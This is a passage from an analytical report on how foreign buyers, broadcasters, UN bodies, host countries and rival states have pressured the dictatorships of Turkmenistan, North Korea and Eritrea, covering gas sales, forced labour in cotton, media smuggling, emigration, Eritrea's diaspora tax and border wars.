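Petroleum Economist's *Turkmenistan sees light at the end of the tunnel* reported that Russia resumed buying Turkmen gas in April 2019. There had been no political change in Turkmenistan.

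### What the gas buyers asked for

The Moscow Times' *Gazprom Tells Turkmens to Make Cuts* quoted Gazprom's deputy chief executive, Valery Golubev, stating the company's demand in 2009: "Either we change the price or the volumes." IWPR's *Turkmen, Russians Divided Over Gas* reported that some observers suspected Moscow was also pressing Turkmenistan to give up plans for export routes that bypassed Russia. Neither demand concerned how the government treated its people.

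Russia once had an obvious reason to raise that subject, because many ethnic Russians in Turkmenistan held both countries' citizenship and a Russian government might have wanted to protect them. In April 2003 Vladimir Putin and Turkmenistan's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, signed a long-term gas agreement, a security agreement and a protocol ending dual citizenship in Moscow. Niyazov then gave dual citizens three months to renounce their Russian citizenship or lose their property and leave. Bohr saw the timing as a strong sign of a bargain, since Niyazov had just survived a coup attempt and wanted Russian support. If so, Russia gave up a claim on behalf of people inside Turkmenistan to get the gas.

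China wants political support that Turkmenistan's rulers can easily give. They back China's claim to Taiwan, and China endorses Turkmenistan's sovereignty and neutrality in return. Turkmen gas has become more valuable to China now that war in the Middle East threatens supplies by sea. Stronski warned in 2017 that China had to be careful how hard it bargained, because deeper poverty could cause unrest in a country that owed it money. A similar fear of instability holds China back in North Korea.

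The European Union did ask for political change, but it bought almost no Turkmen gas. In 2019 the European Parliament declined to approve a partnership agreement with Turkmenistan until the country met human rights benchmarks, including an end to forced labour. This withheld a closer relationship but did not reduce the government's existing income. A pipeline to Europe might have given the EU more leverage, although it would also have given European buyers a reason to keep quiet.

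Leverage in the gas trade has depended on which side had an alternative. In 2006, when demand was high, Turkmenistan threatened to halt deliveries unless Gazprom paid $100 per thousand cubic metres, and Gazprom gave in. Three years later, Gazprom no longer needed the gas. A buyer seeking political concessions would have to ask when it could do without Turkmen gas and nobody else was ready to buy it.

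### Neutrality

Turkmenistan's foreign policy helps explain why so few governments have made demands on it. Niyazov declared the country permanently neutral in 1995, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution recognising and supporting that status. He promised to host no foreign troops and to stay out of other states' affairs. The resolution does not bind Turkmenistan to any particular policy.

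As a neutral state, Turkmenistan has avoided the usual obligations to a patron. It never joined the Russian-led military alliance or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the security group that includes China and Russia, and in 2005 it reduced its role in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. It therefore has no ally that can ask for troops or a base, and regional bodies cannot easily send inspectors.

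Turkmenistan has also avoided making enemies. In the 1990s it kept up relations both with the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, and with the forces fighting them. Later it publicly stayed out of the war in Afghanistan but let American planes refuel in Ashgabat, the capital, while carrying what were officially humanitarian supplies. In the 2012 fiscal year, the United States spent $820 million in Turkmenistan to support its operations in Afghanistan, far more than in the rest of Central Asia combined. The sanctions on North Korea and Eritrea mostly responded to threats to other countries. Turkmenistan's government represses its citizens about as harshly as those two do, but it gives foreign governments much less reason to organise against it.

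According to Stronski, Turkmenistan's neutrality shifted the army's attention from foreign threats to domestic ones, which probably weakened its ability to defend the Afghan border. Neutrality also has not prevented dependence on China, which is close to being a patron in every respect except military protection. Chinese money supports the regime, but no treaty obliges China to keep sending it.

### The demand over cotton

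Turkmenistan exported almost $300 million worth of cotton and cotton products in 2022, according to Cotton Campaign's *Forced Labor Turkmen Cotton in Global Supply Chains* (2023). That was about 3 percent of what China paid for Turkmen gas in 2023. Turkey bought at least $208 million of the cotton exports, mostly as yarn.

The state sets quotas for cotton farms and makes officials responsible for meeting them. Every autumn these officials send teachers, doctors, other public employees and conscripts to pick cotton, or make them pay for replacements. Cotton Campaign, a coalition of rights groups, unions, investors and clothing industry associations, wanted foreign buyers to refuse the crop until this stopped.

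American law bans imports made with forced labour, and Congress strengthened enforcement of the ban in February 2016. That April, campaigners petitioned the customs service to apply the ban to Turkmen cotton, and it did so on 18 May 2018. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Halts Imports of Cotton* (2018) explained that the order covered all Turkmen cotton and anything containing it. It was the first such order against an entire commodity from one country or region. The order is a form of direct pressure because customs officers can hold suspect goods at the port, but its effect on the Turkmen government depends on how much trade it stops.

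The United States bought little directly from Turkmenistan, with imports of all kinds totalling $13.8 million in 2017, according to Supply Chain Dive, a trade news site. The order mattered more to clothing companies that bought from Turkey, where nearly three quarters of Turkmen cotton exports went. Spinners mix cotton from several countries, so a shirt sewn in Turkey could contain Turkmen fibre without the brand knowing.

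Companies had begun to act before the ban. H&M, the Swedish clothing chain, stopped buying Turkmen cotton, and IKEA limited itself to one Turkmen supplier and paid for more training and monitoring on its farms. In October 2018 Adidas, Gap and H&M were among the first 12 companies to sign a public pledge not to use the cotton, and 140 had signed by 2021, according to Cotton Campaign's *Leading the Fight Against State-Imposed Forced Labor*. Despite the boycott, Cotton Campaign found towels made in Turkmenistan on American shopping sites, and home textiles made with Turkmen cotton that had reached Canada through the United States.

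At first the government denied the problem and punished those who reported it. Gaspar Matalaev, who had documented forced labour in the fields, was tortured in 2016 and served a full three-year prison sentence.

### Observers in the fields

The government began to make concessions in 2023, when it let in observers from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, and signed a memorandum with the ILO that September. In a statement carried by Forbidden Stories (2025), a network of investigative journalists, the ILO said that it spent the first year trying to understand conditions and that the 2024–2025 programme was much broader, with help on laws and institutions. The parties later extended the programme through 2026.

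Some changes followed. The Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported that in 2024 the government added cotton picking to its list of hazardous jobs, which bars anyone under 18 from doing it. The government also removed some exceptions to the legal ban on forced labour. Progres.Online's *ILO Observations on the 2024 Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest* reports that 71 percent of pickers earned more than 1 manat per kilogram in that year's harvest, up from 12 percent in 2023. Cotton Campaign's local monitors, usually the government's harshest critics, also saw a modest fall in the number of doctors and teachers forced to pick.

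Much of this progress did not last. During the 2025 harvest ILO observers visited all five regions and interviewed 1,611 pickers, 458 farmers and 1,415 public employees. Ismailov (2026), in *ILO Reports Rise in Child Labor in Turkmenistan's Cotton Fields*, gives their main findings:

| What observers found | 2024 harvest | 2025 harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Field visits on which they saw children | 23% | 38% |
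| Farmers who reported children in the fields | 17% | 34% |
| Field visits on which officials interfered | 23% | 35% |
| Pickers with a written contract | 22% | 7% |
| Pickers afraid of reprisals if they refused | 12% | 15% |
| Pickers paid less than the official minimum | 29% | 13% |

Pay improved again, as did access to food and drinking water, but children were seen more often and contracts became rarer. The ILO warned against treating the results as national estimates, so part of the change could come from which fields the observers visited. But a real increase in the number of children is likely, because pickers, farmers, public employees and the observers all reported seeing more of them.

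The figures on forced labour are probably too low. Only 12 percent of the public employees interviewed said they had picked cotton, and about a fifth of those said that an employer, official or farming association had sent them. But in the northern region of Dashoguz, officials sat in on 62 percent of the interviews with public employees. People who paid someone to pick in their place would also not be counted as pickers. Cotton Campaign's *Turkmenistan Cotton* (2026), which draws on secret monitors inside the country, concluded that in 2025 officials had mobilised public employees of every category or extorted money from them, reversing the previous year's reductions.

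In June 2026 an ILO committee examined Turkmenistan's record on forced labour for the fifth time. A deputy minister told the committee that officials were drafting a presidential decree against forced labour in the harvest, according to Turkmen.news' *ILO Urges Turkmenistan to Eliminate Forced Labor* (2026). The committee then urged the government to abolish the cotton quotas, and the deputy minister replied that lasting results would take time.

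The old practice continued that autumn. Olzhbaekova (2026) reports in *Turkmenistan Cotton Harvest* that oil depot workers in Dashoguz paid about $19 a month, out of wages of around $110, to avoid picking cotton. School employees in the eastern city of Turkmenabat paid $1.50 up to ten times a month. Some of the replacement pickers were reportedly as young as 12. Conscripts had to pick 40 to 50 kilograms a day, and one said his commander kept their pay. These accounts rely partly on anonymous witnesses, but they match what monitors have described for years.

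Foreign attention seems to have made forced labour more embarrassing for officials, and some have responded by disguising it from observers. Radio Azattyk's *В Туркменистане солдат отправляют на сбор хлопка* reports that soldiers in Dashoguz picked cotton in plain black clothes instead of uniforms, and that soldiers in another region had to sign statements that they were volunteers.

### Why cotton brought a concession and gas did not

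The loss of Russian gas sales shrank the government's means of rule for several years after 2009 and again after 2016, which is the third result on the outcome scale. Pressure over cotton achieved the second result, a change in practice at home, but the change was small and partly reversed. The pressure brought in foreign observers, better pay and stricter laws, but did not end forced labour.

The simplest reason for the difference is that the cotton buyers asked for change and China, which buys the gas, did not. The cotton buyers also had less to lose by asking. A clothing company can easily find other cotton and may lose customers if it is caught using forced labour, whereas China would have to replace billions of cubic metres of gas if it stopped buying, and would gain nothing it wants from a freer Turkmenistan.

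Their requests were also fairly safe to grant. Observers who enter with the government's permission, and whose interviews officials can attend, do not threaten the ruler. Paying pickers properly would also cost little. The state wanted about 1.25 million tonnes of raw cotton in 2026. If people had picked all of it by hand for 1 manat a kilogram, the wages would have come to about $64 million at the street exchange rate, less than 1 percent of a year's gas sales to China. The state could afford even three times that wage. Ending the quotas would be harder, because they give the state control over farmers and give local officials a chance to collect money.

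Whether the boycott caused the concession is less certain. The observers arrived five years after the American ban, and cotton was still earning almost $300 million a year shortly before they came. The government also wanted closer ties with Europe, development loans and membership of the World Trade Organization, and cooperation with the ILO made it look like a more acceptable partner. These goals may have influenced the government more than lost cotton sales did.

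Neighbouring Uzbekistan went much further. Its government once forced more than a million people to pick cotton each year, and nearly 300 companies pledged to boycott the crop. The government ended systematic forced labour in the harvest in 2021. Cotton Campaign credits its own long campaign, help from the ILO and the Uzbek government's political will. That political will appeared after a new president took office in 2016 and set out to attract foreign business. Turkmenistan's new president has shown no comparable wish to open the economy, so he has had less reason to respond to the same kind of boycott.

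The pressure could grow after December 2027, when a European ban on goods made with forced labour takes full effect. Turkey is the European Union's third-largest supplier of textiles, and its mills might drop Turkmen yarn if they risked losing European customers. Unlike the American ban, this would threaten most of Turkmenistan's cotton exports, but it would not affect the country's income from gas.

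## Foreign information, human rights scrutiny and emigration

Foreign governments, broadcasters and UN bodies have also tried to limit these rulers through the people they govern. They send in forbidden news and films, publish findings about prisons and executions, and take in people who escape. Nearly all of this pressure is indirect. A radio programme, for example, does not deprive a dictator of money or fuel, so it can limit him only if listeners act on what they hear.

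### Films and radio in North Korea

Almost no North Koreans can use the internet, and since 2006 the law has required radios and televisions to be fixed to state channels. People caught with a radio that tunes freely risk up to three months in a labour camp, according to 38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* (2025). Foreign stations broadcast to North Koreans anyway, and smugglers have brought South Korean series and films across the Chinese border, in recent years mostly on USB sticks and memory cards.

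Surveys of escapees leave little doubt that many North Koreans watched foreign media. South Korea's Unification Ministry interviewed 6,351 people who had left the North by 2020. Of those who fled between 2016 and 2020, 83.3 percent had used foreign media at home, compared with 8.4 percent of those who fled before 2000, according to Lee's *Recent defectors hold Kim Jong-un in lower regard, report shows*. Kim (2025) reports that of 1,241 escapees surveyed by Seoul National University, more than 85 percent had watched South Korean media at least once and about 45 percent had done so frequently.

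Escapees are not typical North Koreans. Most are women, and many come from the provinces next to China, where smuggled goods are easiest to find. People who like what they see of the South may also be more likely to leave. As a hypothetical example, if 60 percent of North Koreans had watched foreign media and viewers were three times as likely as others to escape, about 82 percent of escapees would be viewers, which is close to the ministry's figure.

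A few researchers have questioned people still living in North Korea. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reached 36 residents, 33 of whom used foreign media at least once a month. Jang's *96% of North Korean Residents Have Watched Korean Dramas or Movies* reports that 49 of 50 residents surveyed in 2022 had watched foreign content. These samples are tiny, and people willing to risk answering such questions may also be more willing to risk watching. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that foreign media reached only those who later fled.

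The films' effect on people's beliefs is harder to show. The Los Angeles Times' *North Koreans getting more foreign media than ever, study says* (2012) quotes a 31-year-old man who had believed since childhood that South Koreans were very poor, until dramas convinced him otherwise. ABC News' *In South Korea, a TV show airing North Korean defectors’ stories* cites a 2019 survey of 400 escapees, 60 percent of whom had had access to foreign media. Of those, 30 percent, or about 72 people, said South Korean programmes had made them start comparing their lives.

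The ministry also asked about hereditary rule. Of the people who fled in the five years to 2020, 54.9 percent had a negative view of it, according to Spotlight Nepal's *South Korean survey majority North Korean defectors dislike hereditary leadership* (2024). Even among people who left, watching foreign media was much more common than objecting to the dynasty. The surveys also cannot show whether foreign films changed people's minds or whether people who were already unhappy sought them out.

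### Harsher laws and fewer broadcasts

Kim Jong Un's government regards the films as dangerous. A law of December 2020 set sentences of five to fifteen years of forced labour for watching South Korean media, and death for distributing large amounts. A 2021 law regulated the behaviour of young people, and a 2023 law targeted South Korean ways of speaking. In September 2025 the UN human rights office, which had interviewed more than 300 escapees, reported that North Korea had executed people for distributing foreign series.

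South Korean shows such as "Squid Game" stayed popular after the 2020 law, according to Daily NK, a Seoul news site with informants in North Korea. But people seem to have become more careful. In a survey that The Korea Times (2023) describes, 88 percent of residents personally knew someone who had been punished under the law, and only 2 percent used foreign media almost every day.

Unlike a smuggled film, radio can carry the day's news to the whole country and leaves no file for the police to find. The government jams it by transmitting noise on the same frequency, which uses electricity that the country is short of, so the larger stations broadcast on several frequencies at once. At the beginning of 2025, a listener at 11 pm could choose from 11 stations on 25 frequencies, and on most nights several of those were not jammed.

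In 2025 the American and South Korean governments ended broadcasts to North Korea that jamming had failed to stop. In March Donald Trump ordered the dismantling of the agency that oversaw or funded American foreign broadcasters, and Voice of America and Radio Free Asia stopped broadcasting to North Korea. A secret Voice of America television service into the country ended too, as Columbia Journalism Review's *A Secret Program Allowed VOA to Broadcast Television into North Korea* (2025) revealed. South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted calmer relations with the North, and in July four stations believed to belong to his country's intelligence service stopped broadcasting. His government also switched off the loudspeakers at the border and banned activists from sending balloons with leaflets and USB sticks, according to The Independent.

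By July 2025, according to 38 North's count, daily radio broadcasts to North Korea had fallen from 415 hours to 89 across all stations and frequencies, and only six frequencies were still in use at 11 pm. South Korea's defence ministry then suspended its own station (Vaid 2025, *South Korea halts anti-North radio broadcasts*), which had provided 24 of those 89 hours. If nothing else changed, about 65 hours were left, less than a sixth of the original 415, and 54 of them came from a single South Korean public service.

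North Korea gave little in return. It stopped blasting noise across the border in June 2025 but rejected Lee's offers of talks that summer. South Korea had got slightly more for switching off its loudspeakers in August 2015. It had turned them on that month after North Korean landmines maimed two of its soldiers, and the North expressed regret for the injuries to get the broadcasts stopped.

### Turkmenistan's internet

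Turkmenistan lets its citizens go online, but the state controls the connection to the outside world and blocks most foreign social media and independent news. In *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023), Nourin and colleagues tested 15.5 million web domains from abroad and found more than 122,000 blocked. Many of the blocking rules were so broad that they also cut off more than five million unrelated domains. The government can tolerate the economic damage because it lives on pipeline gas rather than a modern economy that would need an open internet.

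Turkmens get around the blocks with virtual private networks, which disguise the site a user is visiting. The authorities block these too, and exiled journalists report that officials sell access. Foreigners can therefore help Turkmens by providing software, which is cheaper than smuggling and reaches people faster. Software does not make it safer for them to discuss what they read, and both states punish people for organising as well as for being informed.

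### The UN inquiries

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, set up an inquiry into North Korea in 2013. North Korea refused to let the inquiry's three members in. They held public hearings abroad with more than 80 witnesses and interviewed about 240 others in private. In February 2014 they concluded that the state was committing crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement, torture and deliberate starvation, and estimated that its political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people.

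A similar inquiry into Eritrea, also conducted from outside the country, interviewed more than 800 people and reported in 2015 and 2016. Its first report described systematic and widespread abuses, and its second found reasonable grounds to believe that officials had committed crimes against humanity since 1991. These included torture, enforced disappearance and enslavement, mainly through indefinite military service. After the first report, the inquiry received about 45,000 written submissions, most of them defending Eritrea.

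Both inquiries wanted the Security Council to refer the matter to the International Criminal Court. The court can normally try only crimes committed in a member state or by its citizens, and neither North Korea nor Eritrea is a member. Ethiopia is not a member either, so the court could not try Eritrean troops for what they did in Tigray without a referral. Only the Security Council could have given the court jurisdiction, and it has never voted on a referral in either case. China and Russia would almost certainly have vetoed one for North Korea.

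National courts can sometimes try foreigners for such crimes, but they need suspects and evidence, and a sitting head of state is immune. No Eritrean official has stood trial. In 2021 Swedish prosecutors declined to investigate the disappearance of Dawit Isaak, a Swedish-Eritrean journalist arrested in 2001, because they could not expect Eritrea to cooperate. Eritrean refugees had more success suing a company, Nevsun, in Canada over forced labour at the Bisha mine. Canada's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2020, and Nevsun settled it.

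North Korea still reacted to the threat of a trial. In the autumn of 2014, while the UN General Assembly was discussing a resolution on the inquiry, North Korea published its own human rights report and sent its foreign minister to New York. Its diplomats offered a UN investigator a visit if the sponsors removed the passages about the court and the leadership's responsibility. The sponsors kept them, and North Korea withdrew the offer. This suggests Kim's government worried more about the risk that he would be prosecuted than about its reputation. Once a veto looked certain, it had little reason to offer anything more.

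North Korea ratified the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities in 2016 and let the UN expert on disability rights visit in 2017. Eritrea joined the convention in January 2025, and its first report is due in February 2027, according to *Situation of human rights in Eritrea* (Babiker, 2026). Babiker is the UN's special rapporteur on Eritrea, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. The treaty probably appeals to dictators because they can make buildings accessible and provide sign-language teachers without giving anyone the means to oppose them.

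Eritrea also takes part in the review that every UN member undergoes every few years. In its latest round, it supported 126 of the 293 recommendations, according to UN Watch's *Situation of human rights in Eritrea* (2026). But it has never let Babiker in, and by April 2026 it had not answered a request he sent in October 2025. The government has released some detainees, but the UN estimates that it still holds more than 10,000 people arbitrarily, according to Human Rights Watch's *Eritrea UN expert remains lifeline as grave abuses continue* (2026). In 2026 the Council extended Babiker's mandate for another year by 23 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

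Scrutiny may have had a more useful effect inside North Korean prisons. The UN human rights office's 2025 report noted somewhat less violence by guards, alongside the harsher laws. If foreign attention contributed, this counts as a changed practice at home, the second result on the outcome scale, but nobody can inspect the prisons to check. The labour monitors in Turkmenistan's cotton fields had more access inside a closed country than either UN inquiry, and they had the backing of foreign buyers.

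### Who still gets out

Escape from North Korea has almost stopped. South Korea admitted 2,914 North Koreans in 2009, 1,047 in 2019 and 224 in 2025, according to King's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea*. Only 63 arrived in the first half of 2026, more than a third fewer than a year earlier, according to Noovo Info's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026). These figures overstate current escapes, because most recent arrivals left North Korea before the pandemic and had since been living abroad, mainly in China.

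Kim began tightening the 1,415-kilometre border with China soon after he took power in 2011, and the pandemic let him nearly seal it. His government has put up fences and cameras and laid strips of sand that preserve footprints. China, the patron that limits outside sanctions on North Korea, also helps to limit escape by sending back North Koreans it catches. It has reportedly added hundreds of facial-recognition cameras on its side of the border. Since the late 1990s about 34,500 people have reached the South, roughly 0.13 percent of North Korea's population.

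Eritrea has lost a far larger share of its people. The UN refugee agency counted more than 679,000 Eritrean refugees and asylum-seekers in December 2025, with Ethiopia, Sudan and Germany among the main hosts (Plaut 2026, *UNHCR on Eritrea restrictions on basic human rights*). Citizen Lab (2024) estimates that more than a third of Eritreans live abroad, including earlier emigrants. Many fled conscription. At times up to 5,000 people a month crossed into Ethiopia and Sudan, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education.

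Ethiopia and Uganda are now making flight harder. They have suspended the registration of Eritrean refugees, who without papers cannot easily work or prove that they may stay. Babiker heard of security officers in Ethiopia demanding $200 to $3,000 to release refugees they had arrested, and of deportations from Ethiopia to Eritrea. Foreign states can thus reduce emigration without meaning to help Isaias.

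Turkmenistan publishes no believable figures. Exiled media reported in 2019, citing unnamed officials, that almost 1.9 million people had left over the previous decade. Nobody can check that number, but it would explain why the real population seems so far below the official one. Border officers take people off flights without giving a reason. Consulates have often refused to renew passports, so workers abroad must either live there illegally or return to a country that may not let them out again. In September 2022 Turkey, where many had gone, ended visa-free entry for Turkmens, reportedly at the Turkmen government's request.

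### What flight does to a dictatorship

A ruler loses soldiers, workers and taxpayers when people emigrate. In Eritrea the army has responded by searching houses for draft evaders and recalling people it had already discharged. One man who had served for about 20 years had to fight in Tigray after officials sealed his home. Such measures provide soldiers for a while but also give more people a reason to leave.

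People who emigrate can no longer protest at home. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protesting "voice", and argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice because the most dissatisfied people go first. He later examined an exception, East Germany in 1989, where the departure of tens of thousands of people through Hungary encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate. Most East Germans could watch this on West German television, and the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the government. North Koreans and Eritreans have no comparable way to see that others are turning against the regime at the same time.

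Some of Eritrea's political conflict has moved abroad. Opponents and supporters of Isaias fought each other around Eritrean festivals in Giessen in 2022 and Stuttgart in 2023, and German police had to deal with the violence. Nothing similar happened in Asmara. Opponents in Germany can organise in ways that would get them imprisoned in Eritrea, but the Eritrean government can punish their relatives. It detains them, seals their houses or refuses them permission to travel.

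The money that emigrants send home makes families less dependent on the state. Research by Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright found that such money weakens dictatorships with ruling parties, partly because they lose votes. Eritrea has never held a national election, so its government cannot lose votes this way. The government also gains foreign currency from the transfers, because relatives in Eritrea receive them in nakfa, the local currency. Citizen Lab describes these transfers as the state's largest source of foreign currency.

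### Eritrea's 2 percent tax

Eritrea also taxes its citizens abroad directly, at 2 percent of their income. The tax grew out of voluntary gifts to the independence movement. Eritreans in Europe who need a passport, a birth certificate or permission to bury a relative in Eritrea go to the embassy, which works out what they owe, often for many past years. People who fled illegally may also have to sign a "letter of regret" admitting an offence. If someone refuses to pay, the embassy can deny the request, and officials in Eritrea can deny the person's family food vouchers or threaten them with prison.

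Estimates of the revenue differ widely. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned a study of seven European countries, DSP-groep's *The 2% Tax for Eritreans in the diaspora* (2017), which collected these:

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrean government | The tax in 2010 | 15 million |
| Eritrean government | The tax in 2013 | 25 million |
| Eritrean government | The tax in 2016 | 11 million |
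| Kubrom Dafla Hosabay, former deputy finance minister | The tax | 25 to 75 million |
| DSP-groep | The tax | About 100 million |
| An interviewee, second-hand | The tax and all other contributions | 300 to 400 million |

A 2 percent tax raises $100 million only if the people paying it earn $5 billion in total, twice the estimated size of Eritrea's economy. That would take 250,000 people earning $20,000 each. This is possible because many Eritreans have lived in Europe and North America for decades, but most refugees in Ethiopia and Sudan earn far less. The government's figure for 2016 implies only 27,500 such taxpayers, which looks low for such a large diaspora. Kubrom's range seems the most plausible. Even $50 million would be about half of what the government earned from the Bisha mine in 2016.

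Kubrom also told the researchers that embassies hold the tax money outside the treasury's control, so the president's office can spend it on secret operations. He said the government also learns from the tax forms where people live, what they earn and who their relatives are. The tax thus restores some of the control that the government loses when critics emigrate.

In December 2011 the Security Council condemned Eritrea for using money from the tax to arm rebel groups and told it to stop collecting taxes abroad through extortion, threats or fraud, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, by Vote of 13 in Favour, Adopts Resolution Reinforcing Sanctions* (2011). Governments were supposed to act against collectors on their territory who broke these rules. The Council did not ban the tax itself, so each government had to prove coercion, usually with evidence from people who feared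 for relatives in Eritrea.

Enforcement was patchy. Britain had already told the embassy in May 2011 to stop collecting the tax, but reporters found that collection was continuing in July 2013, according to IBTimes UK's *Eritrea Dictatorship Extorts Millions of Pounds in 'Diaspora Tax' Scam*. The Dutch government found no political support in other EU countries even for a joint study. In January 2018 it expelled Eritrea's top diplomat in The Hague over the tax (DutchNews.nl, 2018). Where embassies could no longer take the money openly, people paid into an account in Dubai or sent cash to Asmara. In 2023 Eritrea's embassy for the Nordic countries still required payment before it would issue a passport (Plaut, 2023).

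Courts have taken a more promising approach. In October 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that authorities could not require some Eritreans with protected status to get a passport from their embassy if they would have to sign the letter of regret. Germany must give them travel documents instead. In October 2025 Switzerland's highest court reached a similar conclusion about residence papers. Such rulings reduce the embassy's power over Eritreans who no longer need its documents. But Babiker reports that German offices have not applied the ruling widely, and European courts cannot protect relatives who are still in Eritrea.

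### Knowing without being able to act

Many North Koreans have probably learned from foreign films that the South is richer. But they cannot tell how many of their neighbours agree, and the *inminban*, the neighbourhood units, make it dangerous to ask. Watching films in secret does little to help them find out. Radio Free Asia's own survey in 2022 found that almost half its listeners passed on what they heard, mainly to relatives, friends and neighbours. Such talk spreads news but falls far short of organised opposition.

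North Koreans have shown that they can resist together when a grievance is obvious to everybody. In late 2009 the government replaced the currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. The traders knew without foreign radio that everyone around them had lost money too. Anger in the markets was so widespread that the government raised the limit, and the prime minister reportedly apologised.

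Leaving was the main thing a North Korean could do alone after learning about the South, so sealing the border also weakens the effect of foreign information. Kim does not have to keep out every USB stick of foreign media if the people who watch it can neither organise nor escape. The sealed border also limits what outsiders can learn about North Korea, because researchers and intelligence services rely heavily on escapees and now have very few recent ones to interview.

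Host governments can directly reduce the tax Eritrea collects from emigrants, whatever people inside the country think or do. If these governments issued the emigrants' papers themselves and prosecuted people who threaten taxpayers, the president's office would lose some of its foreign currency. But the tax is a fairly small part of the president's income, and he could still collect it from anyone whose family he can reach.

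## Rival states, the threat of war and overthrow by force

A rival state can use its army to push a dictator's soldiers back across a border, bomb his bases or seize him. Usually, though, it only threatens to do these things. The threat may stop the dictator from attacking his neighbours, but it may also make him safer at home by giving him a reason to keep a large army and treat critics as traitors.

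North Korea and Eritrea have had a hostile neighbour for most of their history. Turkmenistan has not, yet it is no freer. A dictator therefore does not need a foreign enemy to rule harshly, though he may find one useful.

### How a foreign threat can protect a ruler

*Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a ruler who can lose office to either a domestic opposition or a foreign state. In the model, the foreign threat makes him more likely to keep power, for reasons that depend on whether his foreign and domestic opponents want the same thing.

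A foreign state and the domestic opposition have aligned interests if the foreign state would like to see the opposition govern. Unrest is then more dangerous to the ruler, because it may also tempt the foreign state to intervene. He therefore spends more on domestic security than he otherwise would, which gives the foreign state less opportunity to intervene and makes an uprising less likely to succeed.

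A foreign threat can leave a ruler safer than before, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose he values staying in office at 100. With a small police force he has an 80 percent chance of surviving unrest, and a large force raises that to 90 percent but costs him 15. With no foreign enemy he keeps the small force, since 80 is more than 90 − 15 = 75. Now suppose a neighbour will invade if he has only the small force, and would win half the time. His chance of survival with the small force drops to 40 percent, so he pays for the large one and the neighbour stays out. The threat has raised his chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent, although he is worse off because he has less to spend on himself.

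If a foreign state dislikes the domestic opposition as well as the ruler, its interests and the opposition's are misaligned. The ruler's domestic rivals then have to consider that a foreign army might attack their new government if they won. Suppose plotters value power at 10 and failure at −3, and have a 30 percent chance of success. A coup is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 to them, so they try it. If a foreign state would overthrow them half the time after they won, power is worth only 5 to them and the coup is worth −0.6, so they stay loyal even though they like the ruler no better.

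A foreign state may also hold back because it fears whoever would replace the dictator. Bocconi University's *when superpower barks dictators bite*, a summary of the research, suggests that this fear could explain how Bashar al-Assad fought Syria's civil war. He concentrated on the rebels whom Western governments liked best and left the Islamist extremists of ISIS and Al-Nusra until later, betting that the United States would not remove him if extremists might take over. In the model, rulers also have a reason to encourage hostile ideologies among influential people at home, since a foreign state gains less from helping rivals who reject its aims.

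This kind of model can only show what follows from its assumptions. In the example, the ruler needs 15 to spare for the larger force, so a ruler close to his breaking point could not afford it. A threat combined with a large loss of revenue might therefore be much more dangerous than either alone. Extra police are also little use against a neighbour that intends to invade no matter how calm the country looks.

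### Eritrea's border war and conscription

Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in May 1998 over Badme, a small border town, and tens of thousands of people died. In May 2000 the Ethiopian army broke through and occupied about a quarter of Eritrea. Isaias Afwerki accepted a ceasefire in June that put UN peacekeepers in a strip 25 kilometres wide on his side of the border. Ethiopia's army won more concessions from him in a few weeks than either later round of sanctions did in years, without help from inside Eritrea.

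Ethiopia could perhaps have gone on to Asmara and removed Isaias. He stayed in power partly because Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, did not seek to overthrow him and chose to stop. Some leaders of Meles's own party later attacked that decision.

The defeat at first weakened Isaias at home by giving insiders a grievance against him. The G-15 criticised his leadership and called on him to apply the constitution, which Eritrea had ratified in 1997 but never put into force. But Isaias was also able to use the war against them. In September 2001 he arrested most of the group and closed the private newspapers, and his government accused the prisoners of treason, saying they had sided with Ethiopia during the war.

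The border stayed unsettled after the peace agreement of December 2000. In April 2002 an international commission placed Badme in Eritrea, but Ethiopia kept control of the town for years. Eritrea also rejected the commission's decision to give another area, Egela, to Ethiopia and would not work with Ethiopia to mark the border, according to Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026).

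Isaias cited the threat from Ethiopia to justify indefinite national service. A 1995 law set the term at 18 months, but since the border war the government has kept men and unmarried women in military or civilian service for as long as it likes, in some cases for decades. Since 2003 it has also made secondary school students spend their final year at Sawa, a remote military camp, where officers use them for forced labour and restrict their food and water, according to Human Rights Watch findings summarised in allAfrica's *Eritrea Must End Compulsory Student Military Service, HRW Says* (2026).

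Indefinite conscription is useful to Isaias for reasons that have little to do with Ethiopia. Conscripts build roads, farm and staff government offices for very little pay, and young people under military orders find it hard to organise against him. If the Ethiopian threat had been the main reason for indefinite service, the government should have begun to release people after Ethiopia accepted the border ruling and made peace in 2018.

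Eritrea and Ethiopia opened border crossings in September 2018, and thousands of Eritreans left through them, but the crossings had closed again by the following spring. Eritrea continued conscription as before. Human Rights Watch's *A New Generation of Eritreans Enters Indefinite Service* (2026) reports that Isaias presided over the 38th graduation of students from Sawa on 11 July 2026.

The government had more than two years between the peace and the start of the Tigray war in November 2020, long enough to discharge at least the people who had already served for ten or twenty. A defender of the government could answer that the peace never felt secure, since Ethiopia had still not handed over Badme when the war began. The threat from Ethiopia is a fair explanation of why the government first extended service, but it does a poor job of explaining why the government never shortened it.

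The peace also removed the main limit on what Isaias could do abroad. The Tigray People's Liberation Front, or TPLF, had led Ethiopia's government during the border war and still ruled the Tigray region next to Eritrea. While the federal army defended the TPLF, Isaias could not attack the group without starting another war with all of Ethiopia. In 2020 the federal government turned against the TPLF, and Eritrean troops crossed the border as the government's allies.

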